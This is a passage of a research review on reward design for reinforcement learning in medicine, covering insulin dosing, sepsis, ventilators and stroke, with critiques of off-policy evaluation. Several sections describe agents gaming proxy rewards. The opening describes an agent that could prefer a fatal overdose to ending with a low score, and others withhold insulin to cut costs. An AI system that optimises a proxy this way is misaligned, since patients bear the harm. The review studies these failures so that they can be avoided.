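This reward has the same problem as the NEWS2 reward. It is never positive, so an agent can stop losing points by ending the episode. The episode ends when glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. With γ = 0.99, keeping a patient at 280 mg/dL forever gives a return of −2,500. An agent that could not bring the glucose down safely might lose fewer points by giving a fatal overdose.

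Fox and colleagues noticed this and added a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode that way. Within the permitted range, the risk is at most about 400 per step, so the worst possible discounted total for a survivor is about −40,000, and the penalty makes death worse than surviving. The NEWS2 reward would need a penalty for death of about 16, instead of 1, to do the same over 18 steps.

In a test on six of the virtual patients, the penalty reduced the share of runs ending in catastrophic failure from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Fox and colleagues define catastrophic failure as glucose below 5 mg/dL. This is direct evidence, though only from simulated patients, that a risk-score reward can be deadly without a large enough penalty for death.

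When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained agent to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. This made rewards positive at glucose levels between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so the agent gained by keeping the patient alive. Such a reward suits diabetes, where treatment is lifelong, but in intensive care it could bring back the incentive to delay discharge.

They compared their agents with PID control, the most common method in commercial systems that adjust insulin automatically. One version of PID control also received an announcement of each meal:

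| Controller | Median risk | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Ten-day runs with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| PID with meal announcements | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |

The agents had the lowest risk, but PID with meal announcements kept glucose in the healthy range for longer. The agents spent less time at low glucose and more time above 180, as the risk function encourages. Whether this would benefit patients depends partly on complications that take years to develop and so cannot appear in a ten-day test.

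The average risk was also a poor guide to which agents were safe. Performance fluctuated during training, so Fox and colleagues had to choose which version of each agent to keep. When they kept the version with the lowest risk over ten days of validation, nearly a fifth of test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they first excluded every version under which glucose had fallen below 30 mg/dL, the failure rate dropped to 0.07 per cent. Rare failures were easy to miss even in long tests. One set of agents failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but never in a subset of those runs covering more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

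Fox and colleagues also tried rewards for time in the healthy range and for closeness to a target level. The risk function worked best and led to less hypoglycemia. But all of these functions reward the agent at every step, so the comparison does not show how well a reward for survival alone would have worked.

Glucose is also an unusually good basis for a per-step reward because insulin acts on it directly and very high or low levels are themselves harmful. SOFA, by contrast, measures organ failure, which has many causes, and a dose of fluid may affect only some of them.

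### The same score as proxy and as true reward

Fox and colleagues warned that an agent might use too much insulin because their reward does not penalise insulin use. Pan and colleagues built one of their reward hacking experiments around this omission. They trained agents to minimise health risk, but the true reward was the patient's expected cost, which included $0.32 for each unit of insulin and $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by low glucose. Their summary table conflicts with this description, as it gives the objective as minimising health risk.

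Larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so these agents must have used more than that much extra insulin per visit prevented. Pan and colleagues were considering patients who struggle to pay for insulin, but a patient with generous insurance might well prefer the treatment that counts as reward hacking here.

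Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the two roles. Their true reward was health risk, and their proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin. They compared the trained agents with a base policy that imitated a PID controller:

| Policy | True reward (thousands; higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on insulin cost | −599.0 |
| Trained on health risk | −43.4 |

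Each study therefore found harm from optimising the quantity that the other treated as the goal. The simulator can show how a policy affects both health risk and cost, but someone has to decide how much each matters. The choice of goal also affects how to interpret any experiment with SOFA. If researchers train an agent to lower SOFA and then judge it by SOFA, the agent will look successful wherever treatment can lower the score, whether or not more patients survive.

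The proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment looked reasonable before training because lower spending on insulin went with lower health risk under the base policy. This was presumably because the controller gave little insulin when glucose was normal and more when it was high. Training on cost broke this correlation, since an agent can also save money by withholding insulin from a patient who needs it. Vasopressors pose a similar danger. Low doses tend to go with survival in the records, so an agent rewarded for low doses could learn to withhold the drug.

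A common safeguard is to keep the agent's decisions close to those of a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested two versions of this while training on the cost of insulin. Penalising differences in the doses chosen in each state brought the true reward back only to about the base policy's level (−73.4 or −74.8, depending on the formula). Penalising differences in how often the agent reached each combination of state and dose brought it to −47.6, achieving 86 per cent of the improvement from training on health risk itself.

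The first version failed because small differences accumulate. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step chooses doses close to the base policy's, but after many steps the patient's glucose can be far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that no penalty on differences in chosen actions can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. This is a reason for caution about offline algorithms that keep doses close to the doctors' choices, although they did not test such algorithms. Differences also have less time to accumulate in the sepsis task, which has at most 18 decisions per patient, compared with 288 a day for the insulin pump.

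These results are for the best tested strength of each penalty. Researchers could identify that strength because the simulator gave them the true reward, which they would not have had when training on real patients.

### Survival as the reward in a sepsis simulator

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a simulator from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They grouped patients' conditions into 716 states and used the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each state and combination, they calculated how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next four hours. The reward is 1 for survival at 90 days and 0 for everything else. They set γ to 1, so a policy's average return is the share of simulated patients who survive.

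A policy that imitates the doctors saves 78 per cent of patients, and so does one that chooses doses at random. The best policy saves 88 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues found it by value iteration. They then trained five algorithms that had to learn by trial and error:

| Algorithm | Episodes before results settled | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 105,300 | 79% |
| Deep Q-Network | 241,500 | 86% |
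| Q-learning | 285,800 | 84% |
| SAC | 324,000 | 83% |
| PPO | 386,900 | 86% |

Without any intermediate reward, two of the algorithms came within two percentage points of the best policy, but they needed at least 14 times as many episodes as there were patients in the records. Intermediate rewards could be valuable if they reduced the number of episodes needed without lowering survival.

Choudhary and colleagues did not test this, because they aimed to provide a benchmark for algorithms, not to compare rewards. Their simulator would suit such a test well because it includes the average measurements for each state, from which researchers could estimate a risk score. They could then train the same algorithm on survival alone, on survival plus the level of the score, and on survival plus a potential-based version of the score. Comparing learning speed and final survival rates would show whether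 the score helped in this simulator.

Even so, the simulator would probably understate the harm from a bad reward, because it replaces an agent's most unusual decisions with ordinary ones. Choudhary and colleagues excluded doses that doctors had given fewer than about 20 times in a state. If an agent chooses one of these, the simulator responds as though the agent had picked at random among the remaining doses. This is why random treatment does as well as the doctors.

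The ten-point gap between the doctors and the best policy may also be too large. A survival rate estimated from 20 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some doses will look better than they are by chance, and the best policy favors those doses. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the simulator to draw conclusions about treatment, and that its policies may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can be dangerous for real patients.

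### Simulators with rewards along the way

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates longer-term care, in which doctors try different treatments until the disease goes into remission. The agent sees only the patient's symptoms, and diseases with different causes can produce similar ones. The reward combines remission, symptoms and the cost of treatment. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the values as 64 for remission, −64 for an adverse event and between −1 and −4 for the cost of treatment. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) lists a separate weight for symptom burden.

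A reward for reducing symptoms could lead an agent to relieve symptoms instead of curing the disease. Hargrave and colleagues acknowledge this danger in a footnote about one of their comparison policies. That policy knows the true state of the disease and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It works well because they gave every disease state at least one effective treatment. Otherwise, they write, the policy could get stuck managing symptoms. This design removes one of the situations in which a symptom reward would be most likely to fail, so good results in EpiCare provide little evidence about that risk.

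Hargrave and colleagues counted remissions and adverse events as well as total reward, and the algorithms' ranking depended on the measure. A deep Q-network earned more reward than the IQL algorithm but caused more adverse events, even though the reward penalised them heavily.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score more directly, in a sepsis simulator that combines a simplified model of physiology with a neural network trained on MIMIC-III. The simulator can predict a patient's condition after any interval instead of only every four hours. The agent's reward is a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for using vasopressors. The simulator tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety.

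The vasopressor penalty could discourage unnecessary treatment, but it carries the same danger as the insulin cost in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. The danger is less serious if a drop in blood pressure lowers the rest of the reward by more than the penalty the agent avoids. Keeping lactate out of the reward is useful because a rise in lactate could reveal some cases in which the agent improved its reward while harming the patient.

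However, Wang and colleagues also use SOFA to measure how well treatment works, so their results don't show whether an agent that does well would have saved more patients than one trained on survival. Comparing their results with those from ICU-Sepsis would not answer this either, because the two simulators differ in their patients, treatments and measures of success.

### How far simulated results apply to patients

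Errors in a simulator can make a policy look either too dangerous or too safe. Real patients often eat something sugary when their glucose falls, but Fox and colleagues' virtual patients never do, so the simulator probably exaggerates the number of catastrophic failures. It may also leave out some dangers, because it does not fully capture how patients differ or how their bodies change over time. ICU-Sepsis probably makes policies look too safe, because it excludes rare treatments.

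Simulators built from hospital records can also repeat the errors of the policies they are meant to test. If gaps in the records make a high vasopressor dose look harmful, an agent trained on those records might learn to avoid it, and a simulator built from the same records would predict better survival under the agent's policy. That prediction would seem to confirm the policy, but it would result from the same gaps in the records.

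A simulator based on biology can avoid this problem, but it depends on getting the biology right. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Cockrell, Larie and An (2022) simulated immune cells, infection and tissue damage to find ways to control severe inflammation. Every six hours, their agent raised or lowered six of the signalling molecules that immune cells use to communicate. Recovery rose from 61 to 90 per cent over about 21 simulated days, and the policy also increased recovery in four simulated settings not used in training.

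Cockrell and colleagues judged the policy by recovery, so it could not succeed merely by returning these molecules to normal levels. They present the result as a proof of concept because no treatment of this kind has reliably worked in real sepsis and hospitals do not yet have the rapid tests the policy would need.

Simulators provide more reliable evidence about research methods than about treatments. Researchers who have only hospital records must use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would have done if doctors had followed it. In EpiCare, Hargrave and colleagues compared estimates from five common evaluation methods with each policy's actual results in simulated patients, and concluded that researchers could not rely on the methods to predict a policy's performance. They also found that offline learning could improve on a simulated standard of care when it had enough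 data, but not with the smaller amounts typical of healthcare. The evaluation methods might do better on real sepsis records than on EpiCare's invented diseases, but researchers can't check this from hospital records, which don't show how patients would have fared under the policy.

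## Retrospective studies on hospital records

Nearly all the evidence on risk-score rewards in real patients relies on off-policy evaluation. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that studies are largely inconsistent in how they carry out this evaluation.

### How off-policy evaluation works

Importance sampling reuses the recorded outcomes, but gives more weight to patients whom the doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would. A patient's weight, ρ, is the product of these ratios over all the decisions. The most common version, weighted importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the patients' returns, G:

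estimated value = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + …) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)

Suppose two patients arrive in the same condition. Doctors give a high dose to a quarter of such patients and a low dose to the rest, while the new policy would give the high dose to three quarters. The first patient gets the high dose and survives, for a return of 1. The second gets the low dose and dies, for a return of 0. Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability of giving the dose they received, divided by the doctors' probability, so the weights are 0.75/0.25 = 3 and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The new policy's estimated value is the weighted average return, 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9, compared with a recorded average of 0.5.

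This can work well with thousands of patients and one decision each. In the sepsis task, however, the ratios are multiplied over as many as 18 decisions. If the ratio is 1.5 at every step for one patient and 1 for another, the first patient counts almost 1,500 times as much as the second. Yu and Huang explain in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) that estimates vary most when episodes are long and the new policy differs greatly from the doctors'. The weighted version varies less but introduces some bias.

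Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities with a model. Luo and colleagues found that their model's errors tended to be largest where these probabilities were smallest. Dividing by a small probability produces a large weight, so the least reliable estimates had the most influence.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by learning a Q-function for the policy under test. It starts with estimates of zero and sets a target for every recorded step, equal to the recorded reward plus γ times the current estimate for the action the policy would take next. It then fits a neural network to these targets and repeats the process with the new estimates. This is like Q-learning, except that the target uses the policy's next action instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The method can fail when the policy often selects doses that doctors rarely gave, because the network's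 estimates for those doses are based on little data and each round of fitting carries them back to earlier steps.

Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. They start with a value model's prediction, V(s), and correct it using what happened to the recorded patient:

V(s) + ρ × [r + γV′ − Q(s, a)]

Here ρ is the ratio for the current step alone, and V′ is the same kind of estimate for the remaining steps. In the example above, if the model predicts 0.6 for the new policy and 0.5 for the high dose, the first patient's estimate is 0.6 + 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.1, although no patient can have a return above 1. The average over many patients approaches the correct value if either the ratios or the value model is correct, but may not if both are wrong.

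None of these methods can correct for a factor that influenced treatment but is missing from the records. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectory Inspection* that policies that give no drugs have scored well in evaluations of sepsis treatment. This would be expected if the records do not fully capture how ill the most heavily treated patients were.

### Why returns need a common measure

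Even a perfect estimate of the return is useful only for comparing policies under the same reward. A survivor can have a return of 100 under one reward and −6 under another. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) call direct comparisons of value across rewards "ill-posed". To find out whether a risk score helped, researchers have to use the same outcome, preferably survival, to judge the policies trained with and without it.

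Inferring survival from a return that includes a risk score is also risky. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, trained an agent to choose target ranges for temperature and blood pressure. The agent received rewards for changes in SOFA, as well as +50 if the patient was alive after 28 days and −50 if not. The researchers estimated a return of 28.98 for the agent and 27.09 for the doctors, then used a curve relating returns to survival to convert these to survival rates of 88.0 and 81.1 per cent.

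The reward formula implies a much smaller benefit than the curve's seven extra survivors per hundred. Survival and death differ by 100 points, so a gain of 1.9 would mean two or three more survivors per hundred, even after allowing for discounting over three days and even if none of the gain came from SOFA. The curve also underestimates survival under the doctors' own treatment, since 83.2 per cent of patients in the internal validation group were alive after 28 days.

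*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, uses a related check of whether patients with higher predicted returns have lower mortality. A model can pass this check just by identifying which patients are very ill, whether or not the policy's choices would help them.

### Ventilator settings with and without APACHE II

The clearest published test of a risk-score reward is probably the one by Kondrup and colleagues. They trained one agent with the APACHE II reward and another with only the terminal reward, which is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. They used fitted Q-evaluation to judge both agents on the terminal reward.

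| Policy | Estimated value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 | 0.007 |
| Supervised imitation of physicians | 0.572 | 0.002 |
| Agent without the APACHE II reward | 0.729 | 0.002 |
| Agent with the APACHE II reward | 0.743 | 0.005 |

The intermediate reward adds 0.014 to the agent's advantage over physicians, which, ignoring discounting, means about seven more survivors per thousand patients. This is only about 6 per cent of the total advantage, so nearly all the apparent improvement was there without the risk score.

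The gain is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would normally suggest more than chance. But the standard errors do not include mistakes in the evaluation method, and two other results suggest that these mistakes could be larger than the gain. First, a network trained to copy physicians by supervised imitation should do about as well as they do, yet its estimated value is 0.070 higher, five times the gain from the APACHE II reward. Imitation may have improved slightly on the physicians by smoothing out unusual decisions. The difference may also arise because Kondrup and colleagues calculated the physicians' value directly from recorded outcomes but used fitted Q-evaluation for the other policies.

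The second result comes from an agent that Kondrup and colleagues trained with a less cautious algorithm. This agent often chose settings that physicians rarely used. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its average value at above 1, although no patient can have a return above 1. Kondrup and colleagues present this as evidence that the less cautious algorithm overestimates values. However, the estimates came from the evaluation method, so they also show that the method can be badly wrong about unusual settings. The two main agents stayed closer to normal practice, and their estimated values were within the possible range but could still be too high. If the estimate of 0.743 were correct, the agent would nearly halve deaths within 90 days, which is a larger effect than ventilator settings seem likely to have.

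The agent without the risk score may also have been at a disadvantage, because a discount factor of 0.75 leaves very little of a distant survival reward. This discounting would make the differences between actions tiny compared with the network's errors and the algorithm's penalty on rare actions, even though it would not change which action is best in episodes of equal length. An agent trained on survival alone with γ = 0.99 might have performed as well as the one with the risk score.

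The formula printed in Kondrup and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign. If they trained the better agent with it as printed, that agent's higher score would be a reason to distrust the evaluation. Even if they used the right sign, the result is weak evidence for a small benefit, because it comes from five training runs on one hospital's records and the paper describes no test set apart from the validation data.

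### Three rewards on the same sepsis records

Luo and colleagues compared a reward for the outcome alone with the SOFA and NEWS2 rewards. For each reward, they tested ten policies on the whole test set and twelve subgroups, using nine measures and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations across the three rewards. Four of the policies came from offline reinforcement learning and one from supervised imitation of the doctors. The other five were naive baselines, such as choosing doses at random, giving no drugs or always giving the maximum.

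A policy received a win each time it came first on a measure. On the full test set, a deep Q-network (DQN) had the most wins with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for rare actions, had the most with the outcome reward. With the SOFA reward, supervised imitation had more wins than any of the four reinforcement learning policies.

Choosing an algorithm on the basis of one reward is risky because the winner changes with the reward, but the win counts are crude. With only nine measures for each reward, one or two wins can change the order. Four of the nine measure how closely a policy matches the doctors' doses, which favours a policy trained to imitate them. Supervised imitation's success with the SOFA reward therefore does not show that it would have saved more patients.

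The estimates for the NEWS2 reward raise a more serious problem. The doctors' recorded treatment had an average return of −4.39, and higher is better:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Same, with bootstrapping | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Supervised imitation | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
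| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |

Under ordinary weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors' doses and almost as high as the best learned policy. The lead over the doctors disappeared with bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random samples of the patients, so the lead probably depended on a few patients with very large weights.

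The NEWS2 reward may have made this problem worse. Suppose doctors had a 50 per cent chance of choosing each dose they gave. A random policy chooses each of the 25 combinations with a probability of 4 per cent, so the ratio is 0.08 at every step. A 5-step record then has over 100 trillion times the weight of an 18-step record. Since the NEWS2 reward subtracts points at every step, short records also tend to have higher returns. An estimate that relies mainly on short records can therefore make random treatment look good.

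Luo and colleagues tried to improve the estimates by recalibrating their model of the doctors' choices. This made some of the largest weights even larger, and some naive baselines still beat the doctors under every reward.

The results do favour the NEWS2 reward in one respect. With the outcome and SOFA rewards, the value model's largest errors were mostly for patients to whom it gave high values, which suggests that it did not predict survival and death well. The NEWS2 reward, which varies more smoothly, did not show this pattern. If intermediate rewards make values easier to estimate, they could be useful for evaluation as well as training.

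That would be an advantage, but the doubly robust estimates suggest that the NEWS2 values were still far from accurate. The estimates range from −0.14 to −1.55 across all ten policies, while the recorded average is −4.39. Even supervised imitation, which should behave much like the doctors, has an estimate of −0.36. By this measure, giving every patient the maximum dose of both treatments would be one of the best policies. The rewards also have very different scales, so an error in points is hard to interpret without the range of possible returns.

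Reinforcement learning looked better in some subgroups. Among patients whose NEWS2 fell quickly but unevenly, CQL had an estimated return of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for supervised imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. On most measures, it also matched the doctors' doses slightly more closely than supervised imitation did. However, Luo and colleagues defined this subgroup by how the score changed during treatment, so doctors would not know at the start who belonged to it. One good result among twelve subgroups could also be chance.

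Tan and colleagues compared training with and without a risk score more directly. They used records of 25,370 intensive care stays and trained the same algorithm with several rewards, including survival alone and a combination of survival, SOFA and lactate. For each policy, they then measured how far the doctors' doses were from the recommended doses, and whether patients died more often when the difference was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at the start.

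For both policies, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance was associated with about 65 per cent higher odds of death. By this measure, adding SOFA and lactate made no visible difference. A policy of random doses had only weak or inconsistent associations, so the distance measure alone does not explain the result. But the method cannot show that following either policy would save lives. If both policies recommend moderate doses, and doctors give higher doses when patients deteriorate, distance from either policy will be associated with death even if the extra treatment helps.

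### Changing the weight of intermediate rewards

Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much the weight of an intermediate reward matters for ventilator settings in patients with COVID-19. Their intermediate reward was for gas exchange in the lungs, and choosing its weight is the same problem as choosing the weight of a reward based on a risk score.

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models on 1,118 intensive care admissions, using six weights for the intermediate reward. They derived two policies from each model, one of which could change a setting by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first off-policy evaluation. When the researchers evaluated these again using the other five weights, 44 per cent no longer performed well.

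This test is useful because a policy that looks good only under one arbitrary weight is a poor candidate for use on patients. But passing it is not strong evidence of benefit. All the evaluations used the same test set of about 335 admissions, and with so many policies, some would pass by chance. The six versions of the reward also had the same components, so changing the weights could not reveal a faulty one. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires each part of the reward to represent a good clinical outcome by itself, which is in doubt when that part is a risk score.

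They also inspected individual models and found one that had passed every numerical test but was strongly biased against one combination of pressure and oxygen settings. None of the six weights was zero, so the experiment does not show whether the intermediate reward improved survival.

### Bias in the terminal reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that rewarding only the final outcome can also be misleading. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. An agent chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The terminal reward depended on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 6 means death.

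Fitted Q-evaluation put the agent's policy 0.0069 above the doctors' treatment (p = 0.048). Rhee then added an intermediate penalty for patients whose stroke symptoms became much worse within 72 hours, and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The second figure includes the new penalty, so the two gains are not on the same scale, and the rise does not show that the intermediate reward helped.

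Rhee suspected that both rewards mainly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the terminal reward. The agent then earned a reward only if the patient did better than expected. A similar correction subtracted each patient's predicted risk of getting worse from the intermediate penalty. These are the estimated gains with each combination:

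| | Original penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original terminal reward | +0.0101 | about +0.0060 |
| Corrected terminal reward | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Rhee's reported average effects imply the figure of 0.0060. With both corrections, the remaining gain of 0.0025 was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291).

Most of the bias was in the terminal reward. Correcting that reward alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than the apparent gain, while correcting the penalty alone lowered it by about 0.004. But the bias in the terminal reward was larger when the penalty was present. Severe strokes make both early deterioration and later disability more likely, so the two rewards carried some of the same information.

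This kind of correction should not change the gain if the evaluation is accurate. The prediction is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it lowers a patient's return by the same amount whichever drug they receive, much as potential-based shaping does. The large change therefore suggests that the training or the evaluation had counted differences between patients as effects of treatment.

The original terminal reward also had an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which the corrected version lacks, so some of the change may come from removing them. Rhee's analysis of disability after one year avoids this problem because the terminal reward depends only on the disability scale in both versions. Among 35,744 patients, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

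Even the uncorrected gains were small. One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about six hundredths of a point. Other evaluation methods would have been no more reliable. The importance weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the actual sample size. Estimates from the agents' own Q-functions were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

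The stroke task is a poor test of whether intermediate rewards help with long delays, since it has only two decisions and 98 per cent of the patient variables stay the same between them. Its data also come from one registry, where most doctors already followed the guidelines, so there was little room for improvement. But it shows that a reward based only on the outcome is not safe by default.

Ji and colleagues found different faults in a sepsis policy that had no intermediate reward. They reproduced the 2018 work by Komorowski and colleagues, in which the only reward was for survival at 90 days. In one patient state with mostly normal measurements, the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid in four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Doctors had chosen this combination in only 6 of the 632 recorded cases. Their most common choice, in 161 cases, was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor.

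One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, but her notes recorded signs of fluid in the lungs, which more fluid could have made worse. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally withdraw the drugs and monitor the patient first. Six cases are too few to establish that a treatment works, and a survival reward gives the agent no other information about whether the treatment makes sense.

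### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent recent study to use SOFA in a reward. The agent decided each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. Its reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose, each with a fixed weight.

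The agent was trained on 3,608 patients in California and tested on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did, with a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min compared with 0.37.

The reward may favour early vasopressin because it lets doctors reduce the norepinephrine dose. The agent can presumably earn a reward for the lower dose both directly and through a lower SOFA score. The original SOFA, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so reducing norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.09 µg/kg/min lowers the score by a point. A higher return is therefore weak evidence that the policy would save lives.

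The policy's return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). In the smaller group of patients held back from the Californian data, the interval was −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated the effect on each part of the reward separately and found improvements in all of them, including the one for mortality.

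A second analysis is more informative because it measures deaths without using the reward. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate rose above 4 mmol/L, did worse than the doctors' decisions. The study's size and range of hospitals make this some of the strongest retrospective evidence for a policy trained with a risk score.

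But the result was sensitive to how they set up the agent. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, when the agent made decisions every two hours instead of every hour, or when γ was 0.95 instead of 0.99. They also did not train a version on mortality alone, so the study does not show whether SOFA and the other intermediate rewards helped.

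Missing information could also explain the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could account for the association if it changed both the likelihood of following the policy and the risk of death by about 46 per cent. The data included neither the source of the infection nor how quickly doctors treated it. Two further checks for false associations found none. Even a high E-value would not have shown that the result was reliable, since Rhee's inflated gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37.

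Randomised trials are less encouraging. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, cites a combined relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. It advises caution because the benefit in OVISS is larger than these trials suggest. But the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, and a policy that chose the right patients and the right time could do better than their average result. Some subgroup analyses of earlier trials suggest this.

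### Prospective tests

No published study seems to have used a policy trained on a risk-score reward to guide the treatment of new patients and compared their outcomes with those under usual care. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their policy needs randomised trials before doctors use it. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in clinical settings, but gives no results from patients.

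Another trial may answer part of the question. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial (VASSPR) describes how researchers assign whole hospitals, in turn, to one of two strategies for starting vasopressin. Doctors start it when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, depending on the strategy, but they can depart from the strategy for an individual patient.

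The recent review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes the best time to start vasopressin as uncertain, so the trial is useful whatever its result. If more patients survive with the lower threshold, the trial will support OVISS's general recommendation to start earlier. It will not show that the agent's individual recommendations are better than a fixed threshold, or that including SOFA in the reward led to a better policy than rewarding survival alone.

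## Clinical rewards designed to avoid these faults

A designer can use a risk score to guide an agent's learning or to exclude doubtful doses, while keeping survival, rather than a lower score, as the agent's goal. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, so far only in simulators and on hospital records.

### SOFA as a potential

The simplest version is potential-based shaping. Suppose the agent receives 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. The designer chooses a small positive number k and sets the potential to −k times the SOFA score while the record continues, and to zero when it ends. The extra reward is then

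k × (SOFA − γ × SOFA′)

at every step except the last, where it is k × SOFA. With k = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, two patients who both start with a score of 10 would earn these extra rewards:

| Patient | SOFA scores | Extra rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves and survives | 10, 8, 8, 5 | 0.042, 0.002, 0.061, 0.100 | 0.20 |
| Gets worse and dies | 10, 12, 14 | −0.038, −0.037, 0.280 | 0.20 |

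The totals are equal, so only the survival reward differs between the two patients. The agent still learns within one step that a patient has improved, but it cannot increase its total reward by improving the score.

For this to work, the agent's state must include everything the score depends on, such as the current vasopressor dose. The designer can also replace the straight line with a better estimate, such as the share of recorded patients who survived at each score.

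Whether these extra rewards would help a neural network learn from real records seems to be an open question.

### A health potential without a survival reward

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use potentials for a different purpose. In their method, medR, a language model selects important measurements and writes the reward as computer code. The reward at each step is

γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λ × (cost of treatment),

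where Φ is a health potential between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the cost. For sepsis, the potential combines SOFA, lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and base excess, a measure of blood acidity. Old measurements count for less than recent ones, which partly solves the problem of values carried forward for hours. The whole potential also halves every 48 hours. There is no reward for survival.

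Xu and colleagues deliberately left survival out of their reward because, they argue, it is too noisy a signal of how good the treatment was. They also recognise that potential-based shaping is meant to be added to a reward that already expresses the goal, and that their penalty for treatment changes which policy is best.

Their appendix adds up the rewards over an episode of T steps. All the potentials in between cancel, leaving

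γᵀΦ(last state, T) − Φ(first state, 0) − λ × (discounted sum of treatment costs).

The agent can't change the first state, so it can gain only by improving the last potential or by treating less. The sepsis records last up to 72 hours, in one-hour steps. By hour 72, the decay has reduced the potential to 35 per cent of its original value, and discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces that to 17 per cent. In the sample code for sepsis, the patient's measurements make up only a third of the potential. The difference between the worst and best possible measurements at hour 72 is therefore worth about 0.057 when discounted to the start of the record.

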